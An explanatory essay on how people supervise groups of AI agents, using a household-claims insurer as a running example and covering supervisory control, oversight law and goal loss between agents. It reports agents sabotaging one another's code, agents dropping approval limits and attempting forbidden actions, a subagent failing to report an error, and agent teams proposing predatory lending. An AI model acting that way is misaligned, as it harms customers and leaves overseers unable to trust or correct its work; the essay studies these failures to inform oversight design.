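# Human supervision of multi-agent AI systems: goals, visibility, gaming and side effects

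## What it means to supervise a group of AI agents

A person who supervises a multi-agent AI system directs a group of AI agents, watches what they do, corrects or stops them when necessary, and answers for the result. The supervisor may be a software engineer with several coding agents working on one program, or an insurance manager whose agents read and pay claims. The agents do most of the work without waiting for instructions, so the job is closer to running a department than to operating a machine. Pilots, power-plant operators and people who steered undersea robots had versions of this job decades ago, before language models existed, and engineers studied them closely.

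### From one agent to a group

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through the software tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. Ordinary software called the harness turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the results back as new text. An organisation that wants a person to approve certain actions can build that checkpoint into the harness. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" for output that would count as planning in a person, without claiming that the model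 understands or intends anything.

A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or information. They may be linked by messages, by calls from one program to another, or by a folder that both read and write. Some agents may be copies, because an organisation can write one description of an agent and run it many times. Each copy works from its own history of text.

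Suppose an insurer uses four agents to handle household claims. An orchestrator, the agent that splits up a task and assigns the parts, receives each claim and passes work to three subagents. The intake agent reads the forms, photographs and repair quotes and writes a summary. The assessment agent compares the summary with the policy and proposes an amount. The payments agent writes to the customer and sends the money. All four use the same claims database, and one claims manager supervises them. If the intake agent misreads a repair quote of 1,900 dollars as 9,100, the assessment agent reasons correctly from the wrong number and the payments agent pays the proposed amount. Checking either of those two agents alone would reveal no error.

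*From Conversation to Orchestration* (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement hierarchical. Its advantage is that the person deals with one agent instead of four, but the subagents' work becomes harder to see, and opaqueness is the first design problem the paper lists. In Magentic-UI, one of the interfaces it reviews, the orchestrator proposes a step-by-step plan, the user edits and approves it, and the user can talk only to the orchestrator. The paper describes the user's role as moving from driver to "composer". Coding tools use the same pattern. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a lead agent dispatches subtasks and gathers the results, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

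Agents can also work as peers, with none in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents received the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings, and submitted them to a separate arbiter agent, which made the final decision. Nobody told them who should look where, and some built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The group found 266 flaws, against 21 for agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code, but it also used about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds lay outside the directories the separate agents were told to search. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same amount of text per flaw. Somebody has to find out which agent in the forum group is working on what,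 whereas a supervisor of the separate agents can see this from their assignments.

Other agents interact only because they change the same thing. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. The insurer could accidentally create a milder version of this problem if its marketing department ran an agent that tidied customer addresses in the claims database. That agent and the payments agent would form a multi-agent system that nobody designed and that had no obvious supervisor.

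The structure of a group can also change while it runs, so an organisation chart may be out of date within hours. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a case in which a team of agents with only messaging tools settled into two tiers while writing computer-checkable mathematics, with about a dozen helpers acting as deputies between the lead agent and the rest. The same model kept a flat structure on a different task.

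### Supervisory control

Engineers call the human side of this arrangement supervisory control. The term goes back to Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and his colleague Ferrell. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan traces it to the 1960s, when researchers tried to operate mechanical arms and vehicles over long distances. The signal took too long to return for steering by hand to work. To get around the delay, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in 1967 that the operator send the distant machine a goal and let a computer there handle the movements. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) applied the idea to underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

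An operator tells a computer which nut to remove from a bolt using a robotic arm on the seabed. The computer grips the nut, turns it, pulls and measures the resistance. The computer turns the nut again if it holds and stops if it comes free. Engineers say that the computer closes the loop, because it acts, measures and corrects without asking anyone. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define supervisory control in the strict sense as an arrangement in which people set the starting conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information, while the computer closes the loop. They took the name from the way a manager works with staff, who turn general directives into detailed actions and summarize the results.

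They divide the supervisor's work into five steps, which the claims manager would recognise:

| Step | What the claims manager does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Decides which claims the agents may settle, and on what terms |
| Instruct | Writes the orchestrator's instructions and sets the limits |
| Monitor | Watches the queue and makes small adjustments |
| Intervene | Halts payments when a batch looks wrong |
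| Learn | Uses the month's mistakes to plan the next month |

The steps repeat at different speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments at short intervals while monitoring, and gives new instructions after an intervention. Learning feeds back into planning over the longest period. Another version of the list, on the website of HFES, a professional society for human-factors researchers, includes diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis takes more work with a group of agents, because the cause of a bad payment may be two agents before the one that made it.

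Sheridan and Hennessy also saw that one supervisor could oversee many automatic controllers but could not be aware of everything at once. The system should therefore supply only the information a decision needs, present it clearly, draw attention to trouble, and lay out possible responses. They also warned about hierarchies. In normal operation, the separation between levels is efficient because the supervisor can ignore what happens below. When something breaks, the same separation hides the state of the system from the person who has to repair it. A claims manager who reads only the orchestrator's summaries is in this position.

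It is unclear how far Sheridan's framework applies to AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the framework assumed physical systems with a clear ground truth. Anyone can check whether a nut is on a bolt, but two experienced assessors can disagree about whether a water-damage claim was worth 4,000 dollars. An AI agent also chooses its own method, unlike the arm on the seabed.

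*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) tested the framework on 19 experienced developers. Each worked on a real programming task of their own for about 40 minutes with their usual coding agent, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised it. The five steps became seven: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Giving the initial instruction became part of planning, because the agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language. Learning became editing the files that guide the agent next time. Monitoring changed the most. Developers often left the agent running while they did something else, then inspected the finished work, which they regarded as a separate activity.

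Online discussions lean the same way. In 30 threads from Reddit forums for developers, Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. What people write about may differ from how they spend their time, and the researchers had shown the 19 developers Sheridan's diagram before they drew their own, which may have influenced their drawings. Still, focusing on review makes sense for code, which a developer can test before anyone uses it. It suits the payments agent badly, because the money has gone by the time the review starts.

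### In the loop, on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and may step in. The claims manager could be both on the same day, signing off on payments above 5,000 dollars before they go out and watching the smaller ones on a dashboard with a stop button.

Neither arrangement guarantees effective oversight by itself. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that some organisations put a person in the loop only as a formality, in a system whose design leaves no real room for that person's judgement. This is likely to happen when, for example, a manager has 300 approvals to get through in a morning. A person on the loop has to notice the error, understand it and react before the harm occurs, and alert fatigue or the system's speed can prevent any of these. Manheim and Homewood do not consider real-time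 human oversight of an AI's code changes to a complex system meaningful, because even the system's own developers often cannot tell what a change will do. Such changes have to be checked with tests and formal proofs instead. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) likewise makes effective oversight depend on whether the person knows what is going on, can predict the system, has time to intervene and has a manageable workload, rather than on whether a person is nominally in the loop.

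Manheim and Homewood draw a second distinction, independent of this one. They use "supervision" as the general term for both control and oversight. Control is operational and takes place before or while the system runs, to prevent failures. Oversight mostly reviews what has already happened or works at the level of policy. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. At the insurer, a hard limit in the payment software and the manager's signature are both control, while a monthly audit of settled claims is oversight.

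Oversight and control are not always easy to separate. They also count live monitoring as "active oversight" and stepping in as control, so a person on the loop does some of each. They admit that a factory line with a human inspector at the end could be described as an automated process under oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop. They let management choose the description, provided that it documents how the supervision works and how it could fail. Even in these borderline cases, oversight can prevent harm only where some means of control exists. An alarm for unusual payments is of little use to the claims manager if nobody can hold a payment. An insurer that reports "human oversight" of its agents may have the alarm, the ability to hold payments, both, or only the audit.

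### What the supervisor has to know

Whatever the arrangement, the supervisor needs to know whether the group is pursuing what the organisation wants, whether they can tell what the group is doing, and what it is doing that nobody asked for.

The difficulty with goals starts with the specification, which is the goal, limits and scoring that somebody wrote for the agents. The insurer wants fair and prompt settlements, but if the specification rewards closing claims within five days, the group can score well by rejecting every claim that would take longer.

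The manager monitors the group through its trace, the record of the agents' messages, written reasoning and tool use. The group is legible to the extent that a person can work out from the trace what the agents are doing and why. A complete trace does not guarantee this, because the trace of a day's claims may be far too long to read.

Agents can also cause side effects, which are changes that the task did not call for and the specification did not penalize. The assessment agent might "correct" old customer records so that they agree with a new claim. The result for that claim would be right, but the agent would have damaged records that the manager has no reason to check. Developers already run into small versions of this. One developer whom Park and colleagues quote treats any work outside the plan as a problem, "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own".

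Each question needs its own answer. For example, the manager may be able to follow every step of a group that is pursuing the wrong goal.

### What organisations were running in 2026

The claims team is more tightly linked than most of what existed in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two common patterns. Inside organisations, agents helped staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a test could check the output. Facing customers, organisations used narrow agents with strict limits, often in a sequence where only one was active at a time. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a job. They had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect different agents across several business functions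 through explicit protocols. They spoke to a selection of firms and did not draw a representative sample. (Their report sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents, and a team with a single owner, like the insurer's, is in the simplest tier.)

Surveys largely fit that picture. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on a McKinsey survey from August 2026, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents were scaling coding agents. None of these figures separates linked agents from single ones. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* does make that distinction, but gives no figure for multi-agent systems. It reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders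 said they were adopting agents, that a small minority had them in meaningful production, and that multi-agent systems at scale were rarer still.

Two vendors' figures look more dramatic. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025) surveyed more than 500 technical leaders and found that 57% used agents for multi-stage work and 16% used them for processes that span teams. A single agent can run a process that spans teams, so the 16% need not contradict what the Australian consultations found. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, measured a 327% rise in multi-agent workflows in four months across 20,000 organisations, according to *Agentic Shift*. This growth rate is given without a starting level. If multi-agent workflows began at 1% of all workflows, a rise of that size would bring their share to a little over 4%.

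The products already allow much larger groups of agents than most organisations run. According to *Avalon-M1*, the maximum size of the agent swarm in Kimi, a Chinese model, rose from 100 subagents in one version to 300 in the next, while Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that costs rise in step with team size and that returns diminish beyond a handful of agents. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep working to an acceptable standard, which is different from the number the software will start.

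The most recent figures on human approval of agents' changes come from an August VentureBeat survey, which Plumb (2026) reported in October in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, without human approval, or were building towards that within a year. The figure in the July survey was 75%. A different mix of respondents may account for part of such a steep fall in one month.

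## Deciding where a human supervisor is needed

The case for putting a person in charge of a group of agents rests on four premises: agents that work well individually can fail together, they do not know everything the organisation wants, somebody must have the authority to stop the work and be accountable for it, and some actions are irreversible. All four are largely true, but they call for different kinds of supervision. Only irreversibility is a reason to have a person approve an action before it happens.

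### The case for a supervisor

Reid and colleagues give an example of two agents failing together. A contractor asks a company's assistant agent for a flight to Sydney. The assistant passes the request to a booking agent accurately, but leaves out where the contractor is travelling from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Testing either agent alone would probably not have revealed a problem.

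Failures like this are common. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as an agent withholding information or not asking for clarification. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that nearly all the failures in a catalogue drawn from 1,642 recorded runs matched problems that human organisations also have to solve. The booking error, however, has a simple fix. A form with a compulsory field for the departure airport would make the booking agent stop and ask. The premise shows that something has to check the group as a whole, but not that a person has to do it.

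Organisations also want things that they never write down. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. Claude was told to stock what employees wanted and make a profit. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with improved models, better oversight tools and another AI agent as chief executive. The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

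The losses are weak evidence for this premise, because Claude failed to make a profit even though Anthropic had stated that goal. The fish are better evidence, since few people would think to write a rule against them. An organisation can add a rule after each surprise, and better models will need fewer rules. Until models improve, someone who knows the business has to review the unusual decisions, and the agent acting as chief executive was not an adequate substitute for that person.

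The premise about authority is the hardest to dispute. Reid and colleagues point out that a company cannot deter an agent with dismissal or a lawsuit. An agent may also exist only for one task. They want an identifiable person or body to answer for each agent's actions and for the limits on it. But accountability does not require constant attention. The head of an insurance company answers for thousands of claims without having seen them. The claims manager needs the power to stop payments and enough information to know when to use it.

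That leaves irreversible actions, which stopping the agents afterwards cannot undo. An organisation can reduce the number of these, for example by having payment software hold each transfer for two hours or having a database keep the old version of every record. Some actions will remain irreversible whatever the software does, such as sending a rejection letter that persuades a family to give up on a valid claim.

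### Objections

People may be too slow to supervise agents. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues note in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems* that automated decisions sometimes come too fast for anyone to monitor. In a group, one agent's error can spread to the others before a person has read the first alert. Waiting for human approval can also do harm. The Australian telecoms company Telstra has run a trial in which agents detect an equipment failure and move critical network software to working machines. If the agents had to wait for a person to approve the move, customers could be without phone service for longer.

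In such cases a person has to decide in advance. An engineer can specify, for example, which software the agents may move and where. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) lists how to design such predefined checkpoints as an open research question. But most office work is less urgent than a network failure. A household claim takes days to settle, so the insurer loses little if a large payment waits until the afternoon for approval.

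Approval also uses up the time the agents were supposed to save. If the claims team decides 400 claims a day and the manager needs six minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 40 hours. If only 20 of them lead to payments above 5,000 dollars, checking those would take two hours. The lost time is therefore a good reason not to require approval for every decision, but it hardly counts against requiring it for selected ones. Approval of every decision would probably become a formality anyway.

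A more serious worry is that the supervisor will take the blame for a system that they cannot control. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) gives several examples of operators in this position. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and on the Air France flight from Rio to Paris that crashed in 2009, the people in charge could not work out what had gone wrong or how to fix it. After its Patriot missile system fired on friendly forces, the US Army found that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air, procedures were unclear and training standards were missing. The problem may be harder to notice with a group of AI agents because, according to *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming*, people who read coherent, well-reasoned output may conclude that they are in control when they are not.

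Tsamados and colleagues think that the less a person can influence a system, the less responsibility they should bear for it. An organisation that accepts this should either give the supervisor the time, information and authority to do the job, or place the responsibility higher up, with whoever decided to run the agents. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal of the second kind by a researcher named Green, who wants institutions to justify and evaluate their AI systems and submit them to democratic review, instead of relying on individual overseers. Democratic review suits a welfare office better than an insurer, but an insurer's board could demand the same justification from its executives.

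Finally, software might do the job better than a person. A rule in the payment system that blocks any transfer above 5,000 dollars works at all hours and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Reid and colleagues conclude that oversight has to shift towards operational limits and controls that can grow with the number of agents. This seems right for clear, measurable limits, and no insurer should use a person where a rule would do. However, someone has to choose the 5,000-dollar limit, and the rule will not detect 30 unfair rejections.

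An AI monitor could notice them, since it can read every letter. But it may share the blind spots of the agents it checks, especially if it runs on the same model. Reid and colleagues list shared blind spots and language models' tendency to go along with a consensus as risk factors for errors that pass unchallenged from agent to agent. A monitor built on a different model, with access to the original documents, would have a better chance of catching what the group missed. The manager would still have to decide what to do about its alarms.

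### Collaborating instead of supervising

Some researchers question whether supervision is the right model at all. Tsamados and colleagues, who write mainly about defence, argue that supervisory control relies on dividing tasks between person and machine in advance, and that the division stops making sense when circumstances change. They expect systems built on large general-purpose models to make this problem worse, because these systems process more than a person can follow, often cannot detect when a task is beyond them, and are so unpredictable that an operator may not know what abnormal behaviour looks like.

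A supervisor who only steps in when something goes wrong has what they call negative control. They prefer positive control, in which people contribute throughout and roles shift between people and AI agents as the work changes. They set out four requirements for this approach, known as human–machine teaming:

- The people and agents share an understanding of the task and of one another's limits.
- They tell each other when something changes.
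- They can commit to a course of action, so that a departure from it stands out.
- They develop conventions as they work together.

For example, the assessment agent might report that it has no precedent for a claim about a flooded heat pump. The manager works through the claim with the agent, and from then on all such claims go to the manager.

Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for teaming is thin. They cite a review of 76 experiments, which found that researchers had mostly used laboratory simulations and computer games. Most researchers have also studied teaming to improve performance, with human control as a secondary concern. The article's list of the models' limitations is partly out of date, because it includes a lack of reasoning and planning. Agents that can plan and explain their plans should make better teammates than those of 2024.

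Even so, 400 claims a day leave no time to collaborate on each one. The insurer could use teaming for the unusual claims and supervise the rest. The two approaches are compatible, since one definition of teaming that Tsamados and colleagues quote includes a person's ability to step in, revise goals and add constraints. They criticize *exclusive* supervision, in which the person does nothing but supervise.

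Bohr's *Coordination transparency* comes closer to calling human-centred oversight obsolete. Bohr argues that when important outcomes emerge from coordination among machines, the usual interfaces suggest control that nobody really has, and that governing this coordination with tools made for human decisions is a category error. Bohr would replace those tools with logs of the agents' interactions, live monitoring of how they coordinate, built-in points for intervention, and limits on what the agents may do.

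This is a good argument against having a manager review finished claims one at a time. Suppose the intake agent starts labeling burst pipes as floods, which the policy excludes, and the assessment agent therefore rejects the claims. Each rejection looks correct, and only someone who compares what passed between the two agents over many claims would see the error. Bohr's proposal changes what the supervisor looks at, but somebody still has to set the boundaries and decide when to intervene.

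### Who governs which agents

A supervisor can use only the powers that their organisation has. The framework that Reid and colleagues published in August 2026 therefore sorts multi-agent systems by the rules that bind all the agents involved. It has three tiers:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, for example in an online marketplace. Each can stop only its own agents.
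- **Open environments.** No central authority governs the agents. An organisation has to verify whom its agents are dealing with, and distrust them by default.

The insurer's four agents belong in the top row of this list only as long as the customers are people. Once a customer sends a personal AI agent to argue about a settlement, the system includes an agent whose trace the claims manager cannot read and which they cannot switch off. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may overlook this and classify a customer-facing system as simpler than it is. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* warns that interactions between different organisations' agents create risks that current governance frameworks cannot handle. The manager can still control the insurer's side, for instance by requiring a person to approve any settlement that the customer's agent has negotiated upwards.

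Within each tier, Reid and colleagues examine four practices that become harder when agents work in groups.

Attribution means working out which agents and people caused an outcome. With one agent, this mostly requires keeping records. In a group, the manager may have to piece together several agents' histories to explain one bad payment.

Authorisation means ensuring that every agent acts with permission from someone entitled to give it. Agents tend to treat requests from other agents as legitimate, so the payments agent may pay whatever the assessment agent proposes. If the orchestrator starts another agent to clear a backlog, the new agent should generally receive only some of the orchestrator's permissions, and somebody should make sure it shuts down when the backlog is gone.

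In this framework, oversight means keeping the agents' activity visible enough for the responsible people to interpret it and step in. Each added agent produces more actions and messages for them to follow. (Manheim and Homewood use "oversight" mainly for review after the event.) Evaluation means establishing that the whole group, as well as each agent, is fit for its purpose, both before it starts and while it runs.

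These practices depend on one another. A manager with good oversight but poor attribution might stop a bad payment and still be unable to prevent the next one. If authorisation is poor, the manager may not know that the agent responsible exists.

### Sorting the claims team's actions

Reid and colleagues offer a range of controls and leave the choice to the organisation, because the same failure may be trivial in one business and disastrous in another. The insurer can choose controls for each action based on three properties: severity (how much harm a mistake would do), reversibility (whether the insurer could undo it) and speed (how soon the harm would follow, compared with how soon a person could react).

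A severe and irreversible action should wait for approval if it can. Watching is enough when a person would have time to notice a mistake and correct it. The insurer can leave an action to a later audit when mistakes are cheap. One reasonable way of sorting six of the team's actions looks like this:

| Action | Severity of a mistake | Reversibility | Time before harm | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
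| Pay a claim above 5,000 dollars | High | Poor | Seconds | Approve first |
| Reject a claim | High for the customer | Good, if the customer complains | Days | Approve first |
| Pay a smaller claim | Low singly, high in bulk | Poor | Two hours, with a hold | Watch |
| Overwrite an old customer record | Medium | Good, if the database keeps old versions | Until an agent uses it | Watch |
| Summarise a claim for the other agents | Depends on what they do with it | Good until payment | Minutes | Watch |
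| Ask a customer for a missing photograph | Low | Good | Days | Audit later |

Leaving rejections for an audit is less safe than it looks. The insurer can reopen a claim at any time, but will do so only if it learns of the mistake, and customers who give up do not complain. If the manager had to approve every rejection, 30 a day at six minutes each would take three hours, on top of the two hours for large payments. Requiring approval only when the customer had supplied every document would reduce this time.

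All copies of an agent share the same flaws, so a mistake in one small payment may recur in hundreds. If the team overpays 350 small claims by 200 dollars each in a day, it loses 70,000 dollars without any payment reaching the approval threshold. The manager should therefore watch the daily total and the average payment, and the software should stop all payments when either is far from normal. The two-hour hold gives the manager time to act.

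Writing the summary is the action that an organisation would most easily put in the wrong category, because it harms nobody on its own but two other agents rely on it. Software can compare the amount in each summary with the amount on the repair quote and alert the manager when they differ. An error in the summary can also make approval worthless. The misread repair quote would lead to a payment large enough to need the manager's approval. A manager who sees only the summary will find a well-argued case for paying 9,100 dollars, so the approval screen has to show the quote itself.

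None of these six actions is at once severe, irreversible and too urgent to wait for a supervisor. For an action that is all three, an organisation has to rely on limits set beforehand or not give the action to agents. Tsamados and colleagues accept that for some tasks the tolerance for risk is so low that an unpredictable AI system would not be worth using even under human control.

### What the law requires

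The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight, although that duty did not yet apply in December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

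- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The article requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every action, so it allows the kind of sorting described above. Its one fixed approval rule covers systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

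Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer would have trouble meeting that standard if it named a claims manager as overseer but gave them no way to hold a payment. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the Act's split of responsibility for preventing automation bias as uneven. The Act makes providers enable awareness of the bias, but the overseers who might succumb to it work for the organisations that use the systems.

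The European Union postponed these duties in an amending regulation that took effect in late July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues give 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Most systems already in use by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their high-risk systems comply.

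Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will not cover many groups of agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Annex III lists insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, so the household claims team would probably fall outside it. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the oversight rules suit agents. The Act is written as though a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and its risks stay fairly stable, but a group of agents may reorganise itself during a single task.

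Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Reid and colleagues recommend it for governing single agents, which they treat as the groundwork for governing groups of agents.

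## Giving the group goals that match the organisation's

A household insurer wants its customers to get what their policies promise, without long delays and at a cost it can afford. The claims manager turns this aim into a specification for the orchestrator, which divides it into subtasks, and each subagent acts on the few lines it receives. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, calls the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. In a group of agents, this gap can occur at every handoff.

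### From an aim to a subtask

Suppose the manager tells the orchestrator to settle claims within five days, and never to reject a claim for missing documents until the customer has had two reminders. The orchestrator sends the assessment agent a summary of a claim and asks it to propose an amount under the policy. The orchestrator leaves out the rule about reminders because writing to customers is the payments agent's job. The summary lists no plumber's invoice, so the assessment agent follows its instructions and proposes zero.

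The usual design of these systems makes such omissions easy. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation between agents, describes this design in three popular coding tools, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each subagent has its own prompt, a short list of permitted tools and its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The separate window keeps the details of, say, 20 searches from cluttering the orchestrator's context and degrading its decisions. But the subagent never sees the manager's original request, so a limit affects its work only if somebody copies the limit into its prompt or builds it into its tools.

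Orchestrators also work under instructions to be brief. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces one set, which calls for "concrete, well-defined, and self-contained" subtasks and has the orchestrator narrow each request to the output it needs next. This is sensible for avoiding duplicated work, but an orchestrator that trims a request this way may well cut the subtask's limits because they are not outputs, even though a self-contained subtask would include them.

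Information also gets lost when subagents report back to the orchestrator. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator told a subagent to look up GDP growth on the World Bank's website. The site did not allow automated visitors, but the subagent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. At the insurer, an intake agent that cannot open a customer's photograph might leave it out of its summary, and the orchestrator would conclude that the customer never sent one.

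*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how these losses accumulate. If each handoff preserves the original intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after k handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. At a 3% loss per handoff, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is illustrative, not measured. The formula also assumes that no later agent recovers what an earlier one dropped, which an agent with access to the original specification could do. Real losses are less gradual, since the rule about reminders either reaches the assessment agent or doesn't.

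### Limits that turn into remarks

A limit can also reach the next agent and still have no effect. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a summary to an outside vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent correctly notes that the security team has not approved sending it. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that can wait, and the next agent tries to send the summary.

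Sun and colleagues compared kinds of handoff in 1,296 runs in which the reviewer had spotted the problem. When the handoff passed on the restriction unchanged, no agent chose a forbidden action. When it left the next agent to sort out the missing approval, the restriction lost its force in 77% of runs, and agents chose a forbidden action in 61%. Repeated summarising weakened the restriction in 97% of runs but led to forbidden actions in only 32%, so a group can badly weaken its instructions without any forbidden action to reveal it.

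An organisation should not expect rates this high. The researchers invented the tasks and deliberately produced handoffs of the kinds that might weaken a restriction. They also told the acting agent to trust the handoff and not to let a mere caveat stop it. The repairs they tried are more useful to a supervisor. They took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice. Without any repair, agents chose a forbidden action in 85% of runs. The researchers then added four items to each handoff:

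- a label stating that the action must stop;
- the condition for going ahead;
- the person or team who can satisfy that condition;
- what the agent may do in the meantime.

Forbidden actions fell to zero. They rose to 7% when the researchers left out the stop label, but stayed at zero when they left out any one of the other items. A prompt that required the acting agent to request human approval also reduced forbidden actions to zero, but it didn't change the handoff, so another agent could still go wrong by relying on the same text without that prompt.

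### Teams that behave worse than a single agent

The limits in these examples were all written down. Organisations also rely on unwritten limits that come from a model's training, such as refusing to help a company discriminate. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training still works when several agents work as a team, by giving 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Its main results are for Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025.

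Ten of the tasks took place in a simulated consultancy. In each, a client wanted a business proposal, and the researchers based the scenario on conduct for which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One client was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. Its data showed that it earned most from poorer and minority customers who kept refinancing and paying late fees. The agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the final proposal.

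The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coders who approved one another's contributions. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, while keeping misinformation below 5%. The researchers had given the false articles more views on average. The other program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the program was supposed to keep costs down and miss few cases. In each task, no program could fully achieve both goals.

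The researchers gave each result a business score and an ethics score. For the software, they ran the program on new data. The business score measured views or cost, and the ethics score measured misinformation or missed sepsis cases. For the proposals, they averaged marks from 1 to 7 given by seven AI models from different developers. The business criteria came from consulting competitions, and the ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. A low ethics score therefore means that a team fell short of its own developer's standard, and Shen and colleagues do not claim to measure ethics more broadly.

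On average, the teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and a refusal received a nearly perfect ethics score. With refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points.

The bank's request produced one of the starkest contrasts between the single agent and the team. In a blog post about the work, Shen and colleagues give scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agent got 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, because it refused to target poorer customers and suggested programmes to improve their finances instead. The team got 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed identifying customers in low-income postcodes, selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance, and preparing compliance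 plans to keep regulators away.

AI graders might reward cautious language, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap.

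This check has weaknesses. The raters were crowdworkers, who may judge differently from experts in ethics or law. Only one person rated each proposal, and each rater saw only two or three scenarios, so one harsh rater could have skewed the results for a scenario. The software tasks avoid these problems because failures such as a missed case of sepsis can be identified without a rater's interpretation.

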